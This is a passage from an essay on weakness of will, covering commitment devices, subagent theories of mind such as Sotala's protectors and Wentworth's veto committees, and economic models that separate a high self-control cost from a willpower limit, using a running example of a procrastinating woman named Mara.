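The account also explains how someone can feel helpless while still being able to act. If Mara has lapsed so often that she expects to keep lapsing whatever she does tonight, restraint has no benefit beyond this evening, and she is again comparing only 6 with 5. She can still write, but she no longer has the expectation that would have motivated her to.

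### Do people pay to be bound?

A commitment device is an arrangement a person makes to remove or penalise one of her own later options. Someone who keeps to her plans doesn't need one, and a naive person, who wrongly expects to keep to hers, doesn't think she needs one. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that researchers have therefore treated demand for such devices as a "smoking gun" for preferences that shift over time, at least among people who know that their preferences shift.

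In a 2006 study, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested this demand with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or savings goal they had picked. The account paid no extra interest, so its only attraction was the lock. About 28% opened one. After a year, savings in the group offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to sign up, as the theory predicts.

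Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a harsher contract in 2010. Those who signed up paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, their deposit went to charity. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who were offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer had no effect on smokers who turned it down, about a quarter of those who signed up passed because of the contract.

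Take-up of commitment contracts is harder to interpret than these results suggest. *Who Chooses Commitment?* reports a gym experiment in which people were offered contracts that penalised them for exercising too little. Many accepted, and they exercised more. But about half of them also accepted contracts that penalised exercising too much, and no obvious self-control problem would make someone want both. Some of them were probably confused, or just inclined to say yes. Telling people about their own inconsistency also made them less keen on the contracts, whereas a simple theory of commitment would predict the opposite.

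The savings and smoking studies are still good evidence that some people benefit from binding themselves, because a randomly assigned offer changed what people did, whatever led them to accept it. But the share of people who sign up is a poor measure of how many know they have a problem.

### The missing market for commitment

Caplan remarks that stickK is no tech giant, and he treats the low demand for commitment contracts as evidence against all models of conflict between present and future selves. People spend a great deal on things that help them get what they want, so if millions of them were in conflict with their future selves, somebody should be getting rich by selling them ways to constrain those selves.

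The evidence mostly supports him. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, grants that usually only a minority of people in experiments choose to restrict their own future choices, and that they will rarely pay much to do so. In one study, commitment was popular when it was free but unpopular when people had to pay for it. Laibson adds that the market has produced very little commitment without help from behavioural economists and their students. Even stickK was founded by two Yale professors, Ian Ayres and Karlan, and a Yale MBA student.

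But the models don't predict high demand. Suppose that on the Friday before the first of the four Saturdays, someone sells a contract that forces the buyer to write her report the next day. The naive woman needs it most, because she will otherwise miss the best film, but she won't pay for it because she expects to write the next day anyway. The sophisticated woman has a reason to buy it, but only a small one. She knows that without it she will write on the second Saturday, so it would save her only the difference between a cost of 5 and a cost of 3.

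Strotz had also wondered why people don't precommit more often. His answer was that the future is uncertain, so people value keeping their options open. In Laibson's numerical model of this, a person has to do a one-hour task. Each day she learns what the hour would cost her that day. The cost averages $20, and each day of delay costs her $5. Her $\beta$ is 0.7. Before she starts, she can commit to doing the task on the first day, whatever it turns out to cost.

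Take Laibson's illustrative case, in which the cost of the hour varies evenly between $0 and $40. Solving the model for a sophisticated person gives the following:

- *With the deadline*, she pays $20 on average.
- *Without it*, she does the task on the first day when it costs less than about $14.70. On average she pays about $7.30 for the hour and $8.60 for the delay, or roughly $16 in total.
- *With no present bias*, she would wait for a day when it cost less than $20 and pay $15 in total.

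Procrastination costs her about a dollar, and the deadline that would prevent it would cost her four. She is right to turn down the deadline, even though she is biased and knows it.

The result depends on how much her costs vary. If the hour cost $20 every day, a completely naive person would compare $20 today with 0.7 × $25 = $17.50 for doing it tomorrow, so she would put it off every day. After a year she would have lost $1,825 and wouldn't see why she needed a deadline. A sophisticated person would want one in that case, if it was nearly free. Laibson finds that a price of $5, including the trouble of setting up the contract, removes most of the remaining demand.

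His model covers a single task that somebody keeps putting off, and he leaves open how many other situations would make commitment worth more. A smoker or a heavy drinker may lose far more than a dollar by giving in. Low demand for commitment among them would be better evidence for Caplan's view, unless they underestimate their bias or think they may need a way out.

StickK's revenue also excludes commitments that people make for free. In his lecture *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) lists using web blockers, deleting a distracting app, and signing up to give a talk in order to get a paper written. He also suggests that people get restraint from institutions, and argues that even naive people may join organisations whose members have done well, without understanding why. Someone might choose an employer because its staff retire comfortably,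 and never notice that the company pension works by keeping the money out of their hands. If that is common, many people are already using commitment devices without knowing it, though they will be difficult to tell apart from people who never needed any.

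## Parts of one mind in conflict

Most models of present and future selves put one self in charge at a time, but at ten o'clock Mara is watching a video while wishing she were writing. Other models therefore divide her mind at a single moment into parts that want or believe different things.

### The thirsty man who won't drink

Socrates, who denies in Plato's *Protagoras* that anyone knowingly does what is worse, argues in the *Republic* that the soul has parts. He starts from the principle that one thing can't do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and towards the same object, so anything that seems to must have more than one part. When a man stands still and waves his arms, for example, his arms are moving and his legs are at rest. Now suppose a man is thirsty but refuses to drink because he knows the water will make him ill. Something in him pulls him towards the water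 and something pulls him away. By the principle, these must be different parts of him, which Plato identifies as appetite and reason.

Plato adds a third part, spirit, which is the source of anger and shame. His example is Leontius, who passes some corpses near a place of execution and wants to look at them. Leontius covers his eyes and struggles with himself, then runs up to the bodies and curses his eyes for wanting the sight. Because Leontius is angry with his own desire, Plato concludes that anger isn't another appetite.

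Leontius sounds a lot like Mara, but Plato's argument about the thirsty man shows only that people have conflicting motives at the same moment, not that each motive belongs to a different part of the mind. Moving and resting are opposites, but wanting to drink and wanting not to drink aren't. The opposite of wanting to drink is having no desire to drink, and the thirsty man plainly has one. One mind can hold both desires, just as one buyer can like a house for its garden and dislike it for its price. The argument would also produce too many parts. A woman who wants to swim because she is hot, and wants not to because the sea is cold, has two conflicting appetites, so appetite itself would have to be divided.

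Davidson's 1982 essay "Paradoxes of Irrationality" gives a better reason for dividing the mind. A man stumbles on a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, he worries that it might be sticking out of the hedge. He judges that going back isn't worth the time and trouble, but he goes back anyway and returns the branch to the path. His worry is a reason to go back, but he had already weighed it and decided it wasn't strong enough. The worry also causes him to ignore his own principle that he should act on all his reasons together, even though it is no reason to think the principle wrong.

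Davidson thought that causes of this kind are easy to understand between two people. If a gardener grows a flower to lure her neighbour in, and he comes to look at it, her wish caused his visit but wasn't his reason for it. He argued that for this to happen within one person, the mind must contain partly separate structures of beliefs and desires that can affect one another without providing reasons for those effects. The structures can overlap, and he didn't think they had to be agents. This makes sense of how Mara's wish for fun could override a verdict that had already taken the fun into account, but we can't use it to predict on which evenings that will happen.

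### Eric and his protectors

Kaj Sotala's model is more complex. He based it on Internal Family Systems, a school of psychotherapy in which clients talk to parts of themselves. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, he recalls reading the Wikipedia page twice and dismissing the idea as nonsense both times before he came to accept it.

In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala describes a planning subagent that looks for the best thing to do and tries to do it. He also describes "protectors", which exist to keep the person out of situations that were once catastrophic. If the planner heads for something a protector treats as dangerous, the protector overrides it.

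Protectors can pile up, as they do in Sotala's example of Eric:

1. As a child, Eric learns that disagreeing with people is unsafe. He develops a protector that makes him agree to whatever they ask.
2. As an adult, he agrees to so much that he has no time for himself. Refusing still feels unsafe, so he develops another protector, which keeps him away from people who might ask him for things.
3. He can't avoid everyone, so he still promises too much. A further protector makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. He goes on making sincere promises and apologising for breaking them, until people stop asking him to do anything important.

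Each protector after the first deals with harm that the earlier ones cause. The obvious solution is for Eric to refuse more often, and his planner may well recognise this. But the planner has no direct access to what the first protector is guarding against, and any protector can overrule it. Sotala thinks that such towers of protectors work reasonably well for most people. They fail when a person's surroundings are very punishing, or have changed so much that the old protections no longer suit them. He thinks the way out is to revisit the memories behind a protector. If Eric comes to feel that disagreeing is no longer dangerous, the first protector can relax, and the others have less harm to deal with.

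Eric is invented, and his exhaustion is the least convincing part of the story, because a man who says yes to everything will get tired even without a protector. But if a protector is making him tired to excuse him, the exhaustion should lift when nobody can ask him for favours, even if he works just as many hours. If he is just overworked, it should lift only when he works less.

Mara might have a protector too. If a rejection once hurt her badly, part of her may treat the form as a threat, and she would then be watching the videos mainly to avoid it.

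### Bids for control

Sotala also describes how the parts might compete in the brain. In a model he takes from the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and others, many brain systems send bids for or against particular actions to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. When one system's bid is strong, the basal ganglia inhibit the systems behind rival bids. This weakens the rival bids further, until one action is dominant enough for the person to carry it out.

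He illustrates this with someone eating at a restaurant in Jurassic Park. At first, hunger is winning and suppresses the threat system. When two velociraptors come in through the window, the threat system's bid surges, the basal ganglia start to inhibit hunger instead, and the diner runs. Because the winner suppresses its rivals, a fairly small lead can turn into complete control. That would explain why Mara doesn't compromise by writing at half speed.

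Alexander's lamprey model, in which the plan with the most dopamine wins, works in much the same way. Sotala adds that the brain gives some systems' bids more weight than others, depending on how important each system's concern is and perhaps on how accurate its predictions have been in similar situations. Protectors get a lot of weight because the outcomes they guard against seem so bad.

A habit can override an intention even when no protector is involved. Someone is bored, looks at his phone and finds something interesting, and after enough repetitions boredom alone makes him reach for it. He may do this before he remembers that he meant to stop. Sotala notes that programmes for changing habits may therefore begin with several weeks of just noticing the old habit. Once he notices it, his planner can bid for an alternative, such as letting his mind wander. If he finds that more pleasant,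 the alternative gradually gets strong enough to win without the planner's help.

Mara's planner can't simply raise its own bid, and Sotala quotes Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, on why. Minsky was getting sleepy while working on a problem, so he imagined that a competitor, "Professor Challenger", was about to solve it. His anger kept him awake, even though Challenger had never been interested in that kind of problem. Minsky suggests that people need tricks like this because direct control would be dangerous. If the part of us that works could turn off the part that makes us sleep, we would wear ourselves out. This is speculation about evolution, but it fits the fact that people can't just decide to be angry, though they can make themselves angry by imagining things.

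### Does Mara know that she should write?

Sotala asks why people sometimes can't change a habit even though they know it would be a good idea. He answers that "we don't know that such a change would be a good idea." In his view, some subsystems think it would be, others are not convinced, and the system's overall judgement is to carry on as before.

That is close to Socrates' view in the *Protagoras*, but Sotala's reasons are different. He points out that people often change quickly when the new behaviour is clearly better. If someone shows him a faster order for his chores, he just adopts it. When change is hard, he usually finds some real uncertainty about whether the new behaviour is better. A person has often enjoyed fatty food but has only read about what it does to the heart. Distant rewards may never arrive. Looking at a phone usually wastes time but occasionally turns up a very good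 idea.

This explains some failures well, but it is less convincing about Mara, who has spent several evenings watching videos and felt guilty afterwards, and has no reason to expect tonight to go better. Sotala could reply that some subsystem still expects the form to be worse. But if our only evidence for that is that she didn't open the form, then calling the subsystem "unconvinced" means only that it opposed opening the form.

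Her parts could also agree about the facts and still disagree about what to do. The part that wants relief may accept, in whatever sense a part accepts anything, that the application would probably get her a job, but give the job no weight. That would be a disagreement about what matters rather than a gap in knowledge. Sotala's own model allows for this, because the strength of a bid depends on how much a concern matters as well as on how likely an action is to help.

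The word "we" also has two meanings here. Mara can say that she should be writing, explain why, and give her sister good advice about the same choice, so by ordinary standards she knows what she should do. Sotala's claim is true only if knowing something requires every influential part of a person's mind to act on it. By that standard, someone who is terrified of a house spider doesn't know that it is harmless. It seems better to say that Mara knows, but that her knowledge doesn't control everything she does.

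### Willpower as evidence

Alexander disagrees with Sotala partly because he doubts that conflict between subagents explains an aversion to ordinary chores. In a 2021 post, *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower*, he gives the example of a student who feels mysteriously unable to study. A subagent theorist would say that part of the student wants to drop out and become a musician. Alexander then asks what childhood trauma could have made his own subagents so averse to doing dishes.

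He instead proposes three processes: a bias towards staying still, a tendency to favour whatever has brought the most reward in the past, and conscious reasoning about the right thing to do. Each supplies evidence about which action is best, and the basal ganglia combine this evidence much as the brain combines unclear sights and sounds into a perception.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mara's conscious reasoning favours writing over videos by 8 to 1, while past reward favours videos by 20 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 20 to 8 for the videos, so she watches. There are two ways to change the result:

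- *Stronger reasons.* If the stakes rise until her reasoning favours writing by 30 to 1, she writes. Alexander uses this to explain why some alcoholics quit only after they hit bottom.
- *More weight on the same reasons.* If a drug makes her brain count the reasoning one and a half times over, the 8 becomes $8^{1.5} \approx 22.6$, which is just enough to beat 20.

Drugs are Alexander's main evidence. Stimulants raise dopamine in the frontal cortex, where he locates most conscious reasoning. They help people study, but they also make some cocaine users sure they can outrun a police car. Antipsychotics lower dopamine. At high doses that doctors no longer use, patients might sit motionless, without eating or even shifting to avoid pressure sores. Dopamine therefore affects both how sure people are and how easily they act, which suggests a common explanation. But dopamine does many things in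 the brain, so the two effects may have separate explanations.

Commenters on Alexander's post raised good objections. One asked what the word "evidence" adds to saying that the processes have different weights, unless the brain really follows the rules of probability. Vanessa Kosoy noted that a proper Bayesian reasoner, who updates beliefs by those rules, can't adjust how heavily to count the evidence. If so, the drug that gets Mara to write isn't making her reason correctly, unless her brain was giving her reasons too little weight before she took it.

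Sotala replied that he wasn't sure the two theories differed, since both have brain systems competing in the basal ganglia. But the competing systems do seem to differ. Alexander's are the same in everyone, whereas Sotala's protectors depend on a person's history. Alexander's theory is therefore better at explaining why nearly everybody dislikes some chores, and Sotala's is better at explaining why one person dreads a form that another would fill in easily. Alexander's theory also allows Mara to know what she should do and still not do it, because her conscious reasoning can be right and lose the competition.

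He considers why reasoning doesn't always override instinct. Perhaps instincts served our ancestors better, and reasoning still makes bad mistakes, as when people gave up having children to become monks for false religions. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, he suggests that an AI trained by trial and error might have the same problem, because its planning would at first be worse than the reflexes it had already learned.

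### A committee in which everyone has a veto

John Wentworth arrived at the idea of subagents through decision theory, without making claims about the brain. In his 2019 post *Why Subagents?*, he imagines a two-member committee that changes its pizza only if both members agree. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms, so the committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one.

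The committee has no preference between the two pizzas and keeps whichever it has. Economists call such preferences incomplete. An indifferent committee would instead be willing to swap back and forth for free. This committee never trades in a circle, so nobody can exploit it by charging a small fee for each trade around one, even though its preferences may look irrational.

Wentworth argues that the reverse is also true. If a set of preferences covers a finite number of outcomes and has no circles, we can always invent a committee with exactly those preferences. We give each member a ranking of the outcomes, and one outcome beats another only when no member objects. He suggests that people are like such committees because what they want often depends on how they got where they are. Someone might prefer New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if she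 has come from Philadelphia.

A committee like this can get stuck on something that none of its members likes best. Suppose Mara has a planning part and a part that wants relief, and they rank three possible evenings as follows, where 3 is best:

| How the evening goes | Planning part | Relief part |
|---|---|---|
| She watches videos on and off, feeling guilty | 1 | 2 |
| She works on the application until midnight | 3 | 1 |
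| She sends a short version, then enjoys a film | 2 | 3 |

Mara starts the evening watching videos, and she changes what she is doing only if both parts of her agree. Both would rather she sent a short version and watched a film. To send it, she has to open the form, and once she is writing she will carry on until midnight unless both parts agree to stop. The planning part won't agree, because it likes working until midnight best. The relief part likes that outcome least, so it refuses to let her open the form, and she keeps watching videos.

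The result depends on what Mara is already doing. If she had been writing at six o'clock, the planning part could also have vetoed the videos. This fits the common experience that starting is the hard part. But people often stop writing to watch videos, which a planning part with a real veto would prevent. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggests a looser reading, in which only the parts strong enough to block a particular decision count as members. That fits Mara better, but it needs something like Sotala's bids to explain which parts are strong enough.

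Wentworth's argument also shows only that a committee could have produced the preferences, since a single agent who tends to stick with what she has could produce them too.

### An agreement between the parts

Wentworth changed his mind in 2023. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that a deadlocked committee is missing a deal that would benefit its members. Mara's planning part could agree to stop once the short version is sent if the relief part lets her open the form. The planning part would then get its second-best evening instead of its worst, and the relief part its best instead of its second best.

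Their own example is harder. John and David share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy best and John likes it least. Each vetoes any swap he dislikes, so John blocks trading mushroom for anchovy and David blocks trading anchovy for pepperoni. They could both waive their vetoes, but suppose they are offered far more chances to trade anchovy for pepperoni than mushroom for anchovy. David would then lose a lot of anchovy and get little back.

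Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. Before any offers arrive, each man waives his veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that, on average, they get anchovy as often as before, but sometimes get pepperoni, which both prefer, instead of mushroom. More generally, a committee can gain from such a deal whenever it prefers one option to another but can't rank some third option against either. If it makes every deal of this kind, it ends up behaving like a single agent with one consistent ranking.

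If this applied neatly to people, we would expect Mara's deadlock to end. Wentworth and Lorell concede that bargaining can break down, and that parts with different beliefs about the future may not find terms they both like. Mara's more basic difficulty is that nothing holds the planning part to its promise once the form is open. If "just a short version" has kept her working until midnight before, the relief part has good reason to refuse. In Ainslie's account of bargaining across time, tonight's Mara likewise refuses when she has no reason to trust later Maras.

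Wentworth and Lorell also point out that an outsider who arranged such deals could take a share of the gains. They are thinking of financial markets, but a therapist who helps people negotiate with themselves arguably does the same thing.

### Which part is Mara?

Suppose the planning part of Mara's mind bid as high as it could for writing, and the videos won anyway. Her mind as a whole chose the videos that evening, though writing was also among its options. But the planning part, which knew she should write, was unable to make her do it.

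The choice model and the inability model can both be right about Mara if the first describes the whole person and the second describes one part. Similarly, when a minister argues for a policy in cabinet and loses the vote, the government has rejected the policy and the minister has been unable to get it adopted.

But this works only if the planning part had reached its limit. If it could have tried a trick like Minsky's and didn't, it too failed to do something it could have done. And the minister's inability doesn't excuse the government. Whether Mara could have written depends on whether she is like the minister or like the government.

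In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Alexander finds it natural to tell a story in which he is the planning part of his mind, fighting his instincts. The story roughly fits his best guess about willpower, but he isn't sure how true it is. When he tries not to binge on Doritos, he consciously feels both the desire for them and the effort to resist, so if he is whatever is conscious, he is on both sides.

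*Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (Alexander, 2010) divides the mind into an unconscious part that makes most decisions and a conscious part that looks after a person's reputation. A reader objected that she thinks of herself as her "whole, single, undivided mind". She had experienced akrasia, but took this to mean only that she was sometimes conflicted.

For most purposes, she seems to be right. If Mara promised her sister that she would apply, then Mara broke the promise, and her sister shouldn't have to ask which part of her made it. If Mara were only her planning part, nobody would ever be weak-willed, because every such failure would be something that happened to a person, not something she did. The planning part can also be wrong. In Emily, the chemistry student, the planning part favors persevering, but the restless part is right, because she would be better off quitting.

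The planning part of the mind matters more when somebody wants advice, because a person uses it to consider a suggestion in advance and act on it. Its limits therefore determine which suggestions are useful.

### Little people

An old objection to subagents is that their behavior needs explaining too. If Mara avoids the form because a little Mara inside her wants relief, we still have to explain why the little Mara behaves as she does. If we explain that with an even smaller person inside her, we will never finish. Another reader of Alexander's 2010 post complained that its conscious mind was "too homunculized", meaning too much like a little person in the head.

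The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a theory can explain a person by little people inside them without harm, as long as each is stupider than the person and the stupidest are simple enough for a machine to replace. Sotala's phone habit passes this test because it is a pattern in the brain that responds to boredom by producing an intention to look at the phone. The protector that makes Eric depressed less clearly passes. To give him an acceptable excuse on purpose, it would have to understand what other people accept as an excuse, which is a large part of what Eric himself understands about people. Perhaps being exhausted once got him out of something, and his brain learned to repeat it. But then nothing in Eric was aiming at an excuse, and calling the learned response a "protector" overstates what it does.

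A simpler proposal explains akrasia entirely as a conflict between motor programs, without inner agents. The brain can activate several programs at once, such as one for opening the form and one for clicking on the next video, but only one is carried out. On this view, saying that a part of Mara "wants relief" doesn't identify an additional cause. It may also do harm if she starts to treat the part as an enemy or uses it to disown what she did.

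The simpler proposal seems right for habits, but it works less well when someone avoids a task in many different ways. Suppose a friend blocks the video sites for Mara. If her only obstacle was a program for clicking on videos, she should now start on the form. Instead she might rearrange her bookshelves, then ring her sister, then decide that the desk needs tidying. These activities have no movements in common, but they all keep her away from the form. We can fairly describe this as something in her that avoids the form by whatever means are available.

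Even so, a strong dislike of the form would lead to the same evening, because it makes everything else look better. We would have more reason to describe the avoidance as an agent if it involved planning ahead. For example, Mara might keep agreeing to dinners on nights before deadlines without noticing the pattern, though she might do this only because she likes dinners.

### How to test for subagents

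A theory of subagents can explain anything a person does if we are free to add a part that wanted to do it. To make the theory testable, we have to specify the parts beforehand and predict what each will do in situations it wasn't invented to explain.

The veto model can meet this standard. If Mara's relief part refuses to open the form because it expects her to work until midnight, a believable limit on her working time should help. A friend could promise to take the laptop away as soon as she sends a short version. If she starts only on nights when she trusts the friend, that would be good evidence for the model. If the limit makes no difference, the fear of working until midnight wasn't what stopped her.

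Anna Salamon offered a different kind of evidence in reply to Alexander. As an undergraduate, she wanted to leave a study group but felt bad about disappointing the person who ran it. For two weeks in a row, she planned to say she was leaving and didn't. In the third week, she brought a fully written sentence, said it, and left. She has often noticed that scripted actions are easier, and she had taken this as support for subagents, because composing a sentence on the spot also requires the part of her that composes sentences to cooperate.

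Another commenter had a simpler explanation, that a script removes decisions, each of which is also a chance to give up. Small chances of failure add up, as they do for Sripada's drinker with his 200 urges. We could test the two explanations by giving people a choice between several finished scripts, which adds a decision without making them compose anything. They should find this about as easy as having one script if Salamon is right, and harder if the other commenter is.

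The claims of Internal Family Systems are bolder. Alexander explains in *What Is Going On In IFS?* that clients are supposed to discover their parts, not make them up. A client looking for the part that sabotages her relationships might meet a snake called Sabby, who says she has been protecting the client from heartbreak. When the client proposes a bargain, she is supposed to find out whether Sabby accepts, as she would with another person. If clients do discover their parts, Sabby's answer should predict the client's later behavior better than the client's own forecast. Two therapists working separately with the same client should also find parts with the same fears, though perhaps in different forms.

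Reports of success are weaker evidence. Alexander thinks that reconciling subagents works much better in therapy books than in real life. Sotala replied that, in his experience, it works about as well as the books suggest, though it can take several years, and problems sometimes come back in a subtler form. He takes this as a sign of a deeper problem. We would expect problems to come back this way if protectors pile up as Eric's do, but also if the treatment hadn't worked.

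Wentworth imagines settling the matter by scanning a whole brain and calculating what it is trying to achieve, which nobody can yet do with a human brain. He expects that neither picture is complete, but he would bet that the scan would show several optimisers negotiating with one another rather than a single one.

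## How to tell a high cost from a lack of ability

Until someone can do the brain scan that Wentworth imagines, we have to work out from what Mara says and does whether finishing was just very unpleasant for her or beyond her ability. Economists have a formal model of each possibility. In the cost model, she can resist any temptation if she accepts the self-control cost, which is the strain of resisting. In the limit model, she can resist only so much temptation, and she can't take a better action if it requires resisting more than this willpower limit.

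### Two models of one evening

Both models assign two numbers to every option. The judged value, $u$, is how good Mara thinks the option would be, and the temptation value, $v$, is how strongly it attracts her when it is time to act.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, proposed the cost model. The strain of choosing an option is the gap between its temptation value and that of the most tempting option available, so choosing option $x$ is worth

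$$u(x) - \left[\max_y v(y) - v(x)\right]$$

The most tempting option is the same whatever she chooses, so she ends up taking the option with the highest $u + v$.

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2020), in *Willpower and compromise effect*, developed the limit model. Here Mara takes the option with the highest $u$ among those that satisfy

$$\max_y v(y) - v(x) \le w$$

where $w$ is her limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her limit is 7 and her options look like this:

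| Option | Judged value $u$ | Temptation $v$ | $u + v$ | Gap to the most tempting | Open to her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 10 | 0 | 10 | 12 | No |
| Tidy | 4 | 5 | 9 | 7 | Yes |
| Videos | 1 | 12 | 13 | 0 | Yes |

In the cost model she watches videos, because 13 is the highest total. In the limit model she can't finish, so she tidies, which she judges better than watching videos.

The limit model can still explain why Mara watched videos. If her limit were 6, she would also be unable to tidy, and both models would predict that she watches videos. A defender of the limit model can therefore answer Mele's point about Bob, the dieter who could have ordered a hamburger, because a limit can rule out several good options at once. But an observer who can adjust the limit afterwards can make the model fit any single evening.

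To tell the models apart, suppose Mara learns that the job is better than she thought, which adds 5 to the judged value of finishing. In the cost model, the total for finishing rises to 15 and she finishes. In the limit model, she keeps tidying, because a better job doesn't make the videos less tempting.

After subtracting the strain, finishing is worth −2 to Mara, tidying −3 and the videos 1. Since the videos are worth the most, she is akratic in the cost model only if her verdict is about $u$ alone, without the strain. The same is true of Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self.

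### What the gun changes

The two models agree about some incentives and disagree about others, which is a problem for Caplan's gun-to-the-head test. These are their predictions for Mara, with a limit of 7:

| What changes | Cost model | Limit model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Videos | Tidies |
| Finishing gains 5 in judged value | Finishes | Tidies |
| A threat takes 20 from the temptation of tidying and videos | Finishes | Finishes |
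| A threat takes 20 from their judged value only | Finishes | Tidies |
| A prize adds 5 to both the judged value and the temptation of finishing | Finishes | Finishes |

In the third row, a gunman will shoot Mara unless she sends the application. The temptation value of the videos drops from 12 to −8 and that of tidying from 5 to −15, so finishing, at 0, is now the most tempting option. She finishes in both models. In the limit model, she passes Caplan's test even though she was unable to finish until the threat made it possible.

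Caplan could object that a threat gives Mara a reason to write but leaves her temptations unchanged. But nobody is much tempted by a video thumbnail with a gun at her head. Masatlioglu and colleagues similarly assume that a higher price lowers an option's judged value and its temptation value by the same amount. They admit this is restrictive but think it reasonable that things tempt people less when they cost more. If the gun also lowers the judged value of tidying and videos by 20, Mara still finishes in both models.

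The models make different predictions only if the threat changes her judgement but not her temptations, as in the fourth row. In the limit model, Mara then knows that she will die if she doesn't write, but tidies her desk instead. That sounds absurd if the threat is a gun, but less absurd if it is a warning about her health in thirty years.

In the cost model, a large enough change in judged value always gets a person to act. So if someone understands a threat, believes it and cares about it, but still doesn't act, that is good evidence of a limit on her ability. If she does act, we learn little about what she could have done without the threat.

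Rewards have the same problem. In the limit model, a prize that only makes finishing more worthwhile doesn't help Mara finish. But if she pictures herself spending the money, finishing also becomes more tempting, and the gap shrinks from 12 to 7, which is just within her limit. A better test would use a reward that is large but dull, such as a payment into her pension. We would also have to ask her beforehand how much she values the payment, since she might ignore it because she doesn't care about her pension.

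### Temptations she isn't giving in to

We can also take away a temptation that Mara is already resisting. Suppose she is tidying while the video site is open in another tab, and a friend blocks the site. In the limit model, tidying is now the most tempting option left, at 5. Finishing is now within her limit, so she opens the form. Blocking the videos changed what she did even though she wasn't watching them.

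That can't happen in the cost model, because if tidying has the highest total of the three options, it still has the highest total when the videos are gone.

Masatlioglu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a man collecting a rental car. He prefers the economy car to the mid-size one, and the mid-size one to the luxury one. Their temptation values are 0, 2 and 4, and his limit is 3. If the firm offers only the first two, he takes the economy car. If it also offers the luxury car, he no longer has enough willpower to choose the economy car, so he settles for the mid-size one. A firm whose customers overestimate their willpower can profit from this. It advertises a cheap option to get them to sign, adds a very tempting one that it doesn't expect to sell, and overcharges for the middle one.

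Customers often choose the middle option, but they may have other reasons. Someone who knows little about cars could take the available range as a sign of what most people need.

The cost model has a distinctive prediction of its own, which concerns what people choose in advance. Gul and Pesendorfer call the options that will be available later a menu, and they value a menu $A$ at

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

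In the version where finishing has a judged value of 15, Mara will finish. Her evening is worth 15 − 12 = 3 with all three options available, and 15 − 5 = 10 if a friend blocks the videos. So in the morning she would give up as much as 7 to have them blocked, although she will finish either way. In the limit model, with her limit of 7, she would also give something up for the block, but only because it would get her to finish instead of tidying. If her limit were 12 or more, she would finish anyway and would give up nothing. A person who gives something up to remove temptations, even though this won't change what she does, is probably trying to avoid the strain.

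Choices like these let Gul and Pesendorfer measure temptation. Suppose duller videos, with a temptation value of 10 instead of 12, replace the usual ones. Mara still finishes, but her evening is worth 2 more to her, which is the difference in temptation between the two sets of videos.

An observer who saw only her choices on the night couldn't even tell that she was exercising self-control. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that someone with no willpower (a limit of zero) would make the same choices as the cost model predicts if her temptation value for each option were $u + v$. This person always does what tempts her most, but what tempts her depends partly on her judgement.

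One drawback of advance choices is that Mara has to foresee how tempted she will be. Masatlioglu and colleagues use only how she ranks the options beforehand and what she later chooses from various menus, so their method also works for people who wrongly expect to resist temptation. But with only this evidence, it can't detect strain that doesn't change her behaviour.

### A cost steep enough to look like a limit

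In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the strain grows in proportion to the gap in temptation. It might instead grow slowly at first and then very fast. Suppose each of the first 7 units of the gap adds 0.1 to Mara's strain, and each further unit adds 10. The strain of tidying is then 0.7, and the strain of finishing is 0.7 + 50 = 50.7.

This Mara has no limit, but she does what the limit model predicts in every row of the table of incentives. She also opens the form when her friend blocks the videos. With the videos available, she would finish the job only if its judged value, currently 10, rose by more than 44. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed, finite list of options, some steep cost leads to all the same choices as a limit would.

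A longer list can separate the two. In one of their examples the strain is the square of the gap, and a person has these options:

| Option | Judged value | Temptation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 0 |
| B | 2.5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 2.5 |

She chooses A over C, and B over D. When all four are available, she chooses C, which she judges worse than both A and B. A willpower limit can't cause this. The most tempting of the four options must be in one of the two pairs, and combining the pairs makes nothing in that pair harder to choose. She can therefore still choose what she chose from that pair, and would give it up only for something she judges better. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that any cost that rises more than proportionally produces such a reversal somewhere, if the options vary finely enough.

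This test would be hard to run on a real person, whose tastes may change between choices, but we seldom need to run it. Knowing how far the stakes would have to rise is more useful than knowing whether someone has a limit in the strict sense. If only a job at least five times as good would get Mara to write, then she is unable to write at any stakes she is likely to meet, and a friend should plan accordingly.

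### One chooser or two

Gul and Pesendorfer present the cost model as a theory of a single person whose preferences don't change between morning and evening. Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, show that a contest between two selves could produce the same rankings of menus. They call the selves the planner and the doer, names they take from Shefrin and Thaler. The doer cares only about temptation, $v$, while the planner cares about $u + v$. Each puts effort into getting its way, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort.

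In the version where finishing has a judged value of 15, the doer gains 12 if Mara watches videos instead of finishing. The planner gains only 2 if she finishes, because it puts finishing at 15 and videos at 13. The doer therefore tries six times as hard and wins six times out of seven. In the morning, Mara can expect an evening with an average judged value of

$$\tfrac{1}{7} \times 15 + \tfrac{6}{7} \times 1 = 3$$

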